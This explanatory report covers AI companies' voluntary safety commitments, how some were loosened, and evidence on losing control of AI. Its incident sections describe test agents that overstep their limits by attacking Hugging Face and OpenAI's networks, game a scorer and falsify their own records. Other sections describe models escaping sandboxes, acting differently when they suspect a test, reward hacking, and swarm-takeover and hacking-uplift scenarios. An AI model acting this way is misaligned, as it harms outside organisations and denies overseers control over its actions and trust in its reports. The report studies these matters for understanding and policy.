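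A company got no point for a question if the researchers found no public proof, even if it had done the work, so the scores don't show that companies broke half their promises. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report to the public. The lowest average, about 17%, was for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored nothing. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is too high to match its scores for individual companies. Some of those 11 companies may have good security but keep it private to avoid helping thieves, and others hardly develop models at all. High scores can mislead too. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated media, but half of them made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label.

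The differences between questions are more informative than the averages. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, and Wang and colleagues note that the market rewards this. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to share non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection could show that their trust and safety teams had real resources or authority. This is roughly what we would expect if companies do the safety work that also helps them sell. It isn't proof, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments, and the White House didn't set up a system to monitor compliance.

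### The promises made in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. The commitments went further than the promises of 2023. In the central commitment, quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't stay below them. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025.

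Twelve of the 20 signatories published a safety framework, which anyone can check. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that tests AI models, names six that published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, so some counts put the number of missing frameworks at eight. More than a year after the deadline, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no full framework.

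Stelling and colleagues, then at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

The standard was deliberately high for a young industry. A fairer comparison might be with existing practice. A company that copied the best provision any of the 12 had adopted on each criterion would score 54%. Stelling and colleagues also judged only the documents, so a company could score badly despite careful engineering if its paperwork was thin, or score well with a strong framework that it ignored.

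The problems they found in the wording are more damaging than the scores. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who makes the final decision. None clearly defines how much risk it would accept. An outsider therefore can't tell what would break the promise. This matters more now that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

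xAI provides a rare case that is easy to judge. It had committed to sharing test results, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. An earlier draft of its framework had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. When xAI published the final framework in August, it had removed the thresholds.

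In most other cases, nobody outside the company can tell whether it follows its safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that companies hire outsiders to check, and Anthropic and G42 have committed to doing so. Anthropic's yearly review covers whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the safeguards worked.

### The AI Safety Index

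The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts graded the companies. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The companies did worst at preparing for extreme risks from future AI systems, where none got above a D+.

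The institute isn't a neutral judge, since it campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for one. The safety advocate Stuart Russell is among the graders. The graders also scored companies on matters such as military work, so a company could keep every safety promise it had made and still get a mediocre grade. They didn't inspect the companies' internal practices directly. Five of the nine companies answered a questionnaire, and the institute concedes that it had to assume official reports were truthful.

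But one of its findings doesn't depend on anyone's grading. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some made their new pledges depend on what competitors do.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their promises

OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The new version allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

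OpenAI's reason is that once a careless rival has released a dangerous system, the danger already exists, so OpenAI's own safeguards can do less about it. This makes sense for some kinds of misuse. If a criminal can get instructions for a weapon from another company's model, a refusal by ChatGPT prevents little. The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because a second system that nobody can control adds to the danger of the first. The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than the rival also sets a low standard, since OpenAI could meet it by being slightly more protective than the least careful company in the field.

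Anthropic had adopted a similar exception earlier, in a footnote. Williams and Freund describe how it widened in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the Centre for the Governance of AI. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of its policy required only that a rival be about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

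In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Few readers noticed the footnote that qualified this commitment, because the main text sounded absolute. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and removed the promise.

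Anthropic gave several reasons. If one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade others to act, and governments had moved slowly. A single company might also be unable to put some of the strictest safeguards in place. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable government hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Williams and Freund add that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a pause.

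Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, sets out what it now promises when rivals are involved:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no rival is close | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Every rival with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay as needed until it does |
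| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Any other case, including a close race with a careless rival | To "strongly consider" a pause |

The weakest promise is in the last row, which describes the situation that advocates fear most. Economic theory also predicts that a promise would be hardest to keep in that situation.

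The definition of "highly capable" is demanding here, since Anthropic must conclude either that its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or that AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Before 2026, Anthropic also had a lower threshold, which required it to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. In July, it specified that a speedup from AI doesn't count toward the doubling if it only offsets a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic admits that the threshold, which is meant to identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, has been difficult to define.

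Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first and then warmed to it. They doubt that Anthropic would have paused under the old one, and prefer an honest statement to a promise that the company wouldn't keep. They also value the report that Anthropic now publishes every three to six months, which covers the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why the company decided to go ahead. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and it has to bring in outside reviewers only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments and leave out the reporting.

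Anthropic removed the old promise without having broken it. It wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen" and that it wanted to prepare. That is a fair defence against a charge of dishonesty, but it supports most of what advocates say about voluntary commitments, because a company can keep a perfect record by rewriting a promise before it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and its board approves them. The company issued five versions between February and July 2026. Anthropic itself writes that the best way to put its safety recommendations into practice is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers.

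### When companies held back anyway

The best evidence for self-regulation is what some companies have done recently. OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026 but shelved it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

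This was a real sacrifice for a company in a close race, though perhaps a short one, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Customers would also have noticed an agent that deceived them and exceeded its instructions. As with Meta's delay of Muse, we can therefore learn less from the decision about how OpenAI would treat a rare danger to people who aren't its customers.

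Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before releasing the model in October. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot hadn't signed the Seoul commitments, so a company can show restraint without having promised to. But the previous model had scored only 33%, so the public still got a model that was much better at hacking. Moonshot published the new model's weights in November, and someone with the skill and computing power could train the removed material back in.

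Anthropic has gone further in some ways since it dropped its promise to pause. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A pause in general release doesn't by itself stop a company from training more capable models or using them internally, and Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. But the pause is a costly step that a purely commercial company would avoid.

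By its own assessment, Anthropic has also met at least one of its public safety goals early. It aimed to have an in-house method by January 2027 that could find ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' results.

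Embedded evaluators could partly make up for this self-grading. In the autumn, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them, and by November the company had begun working with them. Embedded evaluators can see things that Wang's team and the Future of Life Institute couldn't, including how staff respond when a test goes badly. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October 2026, suggests that such access is useful, since it reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. But invited evaluators can stay only as long as the company wants them, and no law gives them the power to delay a release.

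Advocates reply that decisions like these shouldn't rest with the company, because the people who decide whether to shelve or release a model answer to shareholders rather than to the people at risk. Bengio welcomed the Seoul promises in 2024 but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. In its July index, the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to stop letting its leaders overrule its internal safety advisory group. The institute couldn't establish which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could block a release without the agreement of top executives.

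OpenAI's record supports the advocates' case. The day after Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the New York Times reported that the company's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before OpenAI models started breaking into other organisations' computers. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that the Times story broke while Altman was on stage presenting new products. If both reports are right, OpenAI's caution varied from model to model, and outsiders learned of the dismissed warnings only after the damage was done.

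OpenAI's own staff found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, and a defender of self-regulation could argue that a government inspector who knew the model less well might have missed them. That is a good reason to let companies keep running tests, but it doesn't settle who should have the final say on releases, because a regulator could rely on a company's tests and still be able to refuse a release. Nobody knows how many models companies should have held back but didn't, so a handful of good decisions can't show how often companies decide well.

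### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the newest voluntary commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the accord covers today's frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

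The accord asks companies that train and release frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
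3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This sensible design addresses a weakness. When Stelling and colleagues scored the Seoul frameworks, seven of the 12 companies received zero for internal audit, and most had no senior executive in charge of risk. Advocates care most about the third layer because it would let someone outside the company examine the controls directly.

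It is less clear how much the accord will change. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies that signed already had several of the practices in place. She also points out that existing controls sometimes fail. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems had first bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the open internet. An auditor might catch such a weakness but would report it to a committee of the company's own board, which might have commercial reasons to keep it quiet.

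The accord creates no new legal requirements, and a company that dismissed its auditor would face no penalty under it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", Basu reports. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

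## What is the evidence that developers can lose control of AI?

Advocates had a theory of how developers might lose control of AI long before they had incidents to cite. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute all disclosed containment failures, in which models being tested acted on systems outside their test environments. In every case people could still switch the agents off, so none was a complete loss of control. The incidents support some steps of the theory much better than others.

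### From rewarding results to losing control

After a model has learned from text, developers usually improve it by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scorer grades the result, and an algorithm makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. If the scorer sees only the result, it rewards successful cheating as highly as honest work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts an old example in which an agent in a boat-racing game learned to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking.

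A system trained this way may learn an aim that its developers did not intend. A system that aims to write working software and one that aims to make the tests pass behave the same way as long as the tests are good. Nobody can yet reliably tell which aim a network has learned by examining its internals, and its behaviour reveals the difference only when the two aims conflict.

An AI can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more money, computing power and access, and if nobody switches it off. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it's switched off. The robot needs only a task and enough understanding to see what would interrupt it to resist its off switch, even if it has no survival instinct or ill will.

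The damage an agent can do depends on how capable it is. A weak agent that takes passwords it shouldn't have is a nuisance, but a more capable one might take them unnoticed or in ways that people can't reverse. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that an AI system could learn to deceive from human behaviour or through reinforcement learning, and that it could run many copies of itself that communicate quickly.

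The middle steps are the most open to doubt. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, objected in 2022 that reward shapes a system's behaviour but does not necessarily become something the system seeks. An agent with a small task, such as booking a flight, also gains little from seizing power because it can complete the task without it.

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Science, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including Bengio and Russell, focus on agents that plan far ahead. They argue that if an advanced system's objective is to maximise its reward, and people can withhold that reward, the system has a strong incentive to take control of the reward away from them if it gets the chance.

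A hypothetical example shows why the planning horizon matters. An agent that obeys its operators earns one point a day, but each day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they will stop the points for good. If it instead tries to seize control of the points, it has a 50% chance of securing them permanently and otherwise gets nothing. If it plans 100 days ahead, it expects about 95 points from obeying and 50 from trying to seize control. If it plans 10,000 days ahead, it expects about 1,000 points from obeying and 5,000 from trying to seize control.

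### Why testing may not settle the matter

Cohen and his co-authors think tests are unlikely to reveal this tendency in a sufficiently capable agent. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen worked, explains that testers have to give a system an opportunity to escape human control to find out whether it would. A capable system may notice if the opportunity is fake and behave well, but if the opportunity is real, the test itself could cause the disaster. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes agents that might behave harmlessly until a set date, or misbehave only when their supervisors aren't watching.

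Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind. Their argument makes the danger very hard to disprove, because a system could pass a safety test either because it is safe or because it is hiding unsafe behaviour. Researchers try to tell the difference by examining a model's internal activity and its chain of thought, the working notes it writes before acting. When they say that an agent "believed" or "wanted" something, they are usually summarising these notes and the actions that followed.

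### What OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a secret string, the "flag". The instructions said that any other method would fail. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. OpenAI ran them with reduced safeguards to see what they could do.

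Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. Many of the agents did not know that their tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way.

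On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it. Within hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages, and about 1,200 eventually posted over 70,000 messages and files. The agents soon worked out the flags and could have passed by submitting them. But they had read the research paper behind ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version did not include.

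The agents targeted Hugging Face largely because they expected to find information about the scorer there. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 of them were taking part in the attack. One agent wrote in its notes that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but continued. Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline, then treated the post as permission. A few refused, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". More than 90% of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the message board at the time joined in.

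METR used AI to classify the motives that 100 of the attackers had written down. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 66 in gaining shared infrastructure or login credentials more generally. The second finding fits the theory's claim that agents will collect resources because resources are useful for many purposes.

By comparison, the incident is poor evidence for the prediction that AI systems will try to avoid shutdown. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks so that others could learn from the results, and one coordinator asked a volunteer to accept "permadeath". This behavior is consistent with the theory, which predicts that a system will protect itself only as far as this serves its aim, because these agents had come to treat the group's aim as their own.

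Some agents also falsified records of their own actions. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All were small, obvious experiments. Whenever agents explained why they wanted to alter records, they meant to fool the automated scorer, not a person.

The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and the credentials for the company's messaging platform. After Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, agents attacked OpenAI's internal networks and gained administrator access to a research cluster. An alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei (2026) calls the economic damage minimal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

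OpenAI could stop the agents once it understood what they were doing, but that took 11 days from the first message on the July board. It had also missed earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, agents caused an outage that led to a security investigation, and OpenAI restarted the tests a few days later without understanding what the agents' messages meant.

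OpenAI attributes much of the behaviour to training. Its researchers reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model and found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages between agents both became more common during the run. Training had rewarded the cheating. This is unusually direct evidence for the first two steps of the advocates' argument, because an unwanted habit grew during training and then appeared in an attack on a real company.

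### What remains disputed about the attack

OpenAI and METR disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that a primary driver was agents looking up solutions online, while METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. The difference matters because stealing answers is a narrower aim than trying to take control of the scoring. The incident was large enough that both motives could have played a part, and OpenAI also describes how the agents' ideas about the scorer kept them going.

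Nobody has established whether the agents would have done something worse if doing so had helped them. METR had agreed not to investigate that question, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or the later break-in at OpenAI itself. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time. METR doesn't know why, so the attack may have been limited partly by luck.

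METR's investigation was independent, but OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes anything important that OpenAI removed. METR couldn't run the main research model. It also had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. METR saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol lied but couldn't rule it out.

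### The incidents at Anthropic and in Britain

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. Irregular, an outside testing company, had built the test environments. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies they did, so they could reach real systems without breaking out of the test environment.

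The three models involved reacted differently when they met signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, its notes eventually recognised that the system was real, but it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Its notes had said that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that the internet was a simulation, partly because the date was 2026.
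- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems. The models had explained away evidence that conflicted with what they had been told, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic then added a fourth case, from January, that the first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

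Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A developer that ran 1,000 tests would have about a 4% chance of seeing behaviour that rare at least once. Customers run agents far more than 1,000 times, though usually with safeguards that these tests left out.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found much higher rates in late July. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent invented online identities to trick a real person into running malicious code, according to The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*. The institute's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), says the attempts failed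 and caused no known harm.

The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did something it should not have in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

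### Are these just security failures?

A sceptic could say that in each case somebody built an insecure test environment, turned off the protections and told a hacking program to hack. Willison, a software developer, wrote that the British institute had "accidentally attacked other companies", which puts the responsibility on the people running the test. This fits the wider view that AI is a normal technology that ordinary engineering can make safe.

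OpenAI's own findings give this view considerable support. In an evaluation OpenAI designed after the attack, its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring chains of thought but hadn't applied it to these tests. OpenAI says the version in use by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

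But a security failure explains only how the agents got out, not why they looked for a way out or why so many carried on after writing that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI had told its agents which method to use, and they put enormous effort into getting around that rule. Anthropic had strong reason to prefer the operational explanation, but within about a month it no longer considered that explanation complete.

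If AI models tend to look for ways around their limits, security is not the whole problem, and a well-built sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that contains this year's model may not contain next year's. OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws to escape from a sandbox that the company had tested.

The attack seems unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, though Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected it was. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models after the attack and still had its largest planned training run on hold in late August. METR had already documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

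### What controlled tests show

Experiments can separate causes more easily than incidents can. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments known to allow cheating. In simulations of that summer's incidents, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't misbehave as much.

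The experiment supports the link between rewarding cheating and dangerous behaviour. Real training environments are much less flawed than the experiment's, but some still have problems. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in the spring, it flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems including reward hacking and broken tasks. It repaired them before using them again, but acknowledges that it still misses some flawed environments.

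Newer models do better in some tests. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Anthropic's models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. The study also found that simple measures, such as telling the model the sandbox's rules, could cut how often models reached outside by up to 96%. Newer models had improved more in what they did after reaching outside. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

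These results are encouraging, but the newer models are also more likely to suspect that they are being tested. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic examined its models' internal activity during a set of behavioural tests. It judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in a separate British test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

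Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of the situations it thinks are real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 96% of its tests, testers will see it misbehave in only 0.4% of them, which understates the real rate by a factor of 25. But a model may also behave worse when it thinks nothing is at stake. Mythos 5, for example, uploaded malicious software to the real internet after concluding that the internet was simulated. In a post, cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how much, or in which direction, suspicion changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

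Tests still detect a good deal of misbehavior. Before the summer's incidents became known, Anthropic had written in its safety documentation for Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity suggested it registered them as wrong. This is evidence against the strongest version of Cohen's argument, at least for today's models. In its documentation for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the added uncertainty from the incidents.

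### Why AI that builds AI worries advocates

Recursive self-improvement would make these problems harder to fix in time. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. If one generation took 12 months to build and each later one took half as long as the last, the fourth would take only six weeks. That fourth generation would also be more capable than any model researchers had studied before.

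A model's faults might also pass to its successor. A model that cheats on its tasks could write flawed training environments for the next model, or falsely report that a safety test had gone well. People would need to use AI to check work on this scale, as METR did with its transcripts, and would then have to trust that AI.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found that models are still weak at inventing training methods, an important part of this work. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), it asked two models to invent one as good as a recent human method they had not been exposed to. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method.

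This is good evidence against the idea that AI can already replace the people who do AI research. But it concerns a single invention, and AI can speed up research without inventing anything. If researchers spend three-quarters of their time writing code and running experiments, and AI makes that part ten times faster, the whole job goes about three times faster even if people still supply every idea. The gain would be smaller if experiments had to wait for computing power.

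Epoch AI also found that the models' write-ups overstated their results. This may matter more for safety than the low scores, because a laboratory relying on such reports could believe it had solved a problem when it hadn't.

### Could a swarm take over the internet?

The incidents prompted an open letter from scientists and a warning from Amodei. He wrote in September that he worried a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, using a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, but he gave no probability or calculation.

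The trend he relies on is real. If the length of tasks agents can finish keeps growing at the rate the United Nations panel cites, it will increase roughly two- to eightfold over his period. OpenAI's agents had already found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and divided the work among hundreds of agents, without anyone directing them.

However, taking over the entire internet would be a far larger step than breaking into one company. The Conficker worm infected millions of computers from 2008, but these were still a small part of the internet. NotPetya, a 2017 attack that the White House blamed on Russia, did about $10 billion of damage, and Amodei's figure would be at least 20 times that.

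A swarm also needs computers to run on. OpenAI's agents ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could end their work by stopping the tests. Most hijacked laptops and routers couldn't run a frontier model. To survive a shutdown by its developer, a swarm would have to copy the model's weights to powerful machines elsewhere and run there without the machines' owners noticing. This makes the security of weights and data centres especially important.

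His estimate also assumes that alignment and defences won't improve enough to offset the gain in ability. The tests of newer Claude models give some reason to doubt that assumption, and defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws. But OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that progress on alignment isn't steady.

A literal takeover of the entire internet by September 2027 looks unlikely on the public evidence. A swarm of agents that breaks into many organisations at once and costs them billions is much more plausible, because it would require more of the abilities that OpenAI's agents showed in July and a developer that again took days to notice.

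## What harm to society do they expect even if AI stays under control?

Safety advocates expect serious harm even from perfectly obedient AI, because some people will tell it to do things like break into a hospital's network. This concern is separate from the power AI may give its owners. They worry most about cyberattacks and biological weapons, because a few attackers could hurt millions of people. Many advocates also share the public's worries about jobs, fraud, and chatbots that harm vulnerable users. The evidence is much better for some of these harms than for others.

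### Hacking with less skill

Breaking into a company's network normally takes years of practice, or the money to hire someone who has it. Many would-be criminals have neither, which has protected a lot of badly secured organisations. AI can reduce the skill needed by finding a flaw in the software, writing the code to exploit it and working out what to do next. Researchers call the extra ability a person gets from AI "uplift".

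Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work, because it was so good at hacking. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. Two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises, and no model could solve an expert-level one until April 2025. AISI also had Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a skilled person about 20 hours, and the model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

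A newer version of the same model soon managed it in six of ten attempts and also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a rate of almost sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both beat the trend, but AISI's estimates for the best models are rough because it has only six tasks that take people eight hours or more.

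The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. Nobody was defending them, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the testers had already given it access to the network. AISI can't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems, but concludes that it can attack small, weakly defended ones by itself. Those could include the systems of a clinic or a town council with one overworked technician.

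Criminals had already used weaker models. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one person had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health and emergency services, and demand ransoms. Another was selling ransomware that he apparently couldn't have written himself. That November, the company reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 targets. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work, and a few of the break-ins succeeded.

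Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further cases up to August 2026. None of the hacking cases involved its strongest models, Mythos and Fable. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* reports the company's claim that even people working alone can now create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier. Anthropic chose the most notable cases for its report and says they are not typical, so they show what is possible but not how often it happens. There is even less controlled evidence about beginners. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) found that AI helped a newcomer to hacking contests with strategy and confidence, but it followed only one person, who already worked in IT.

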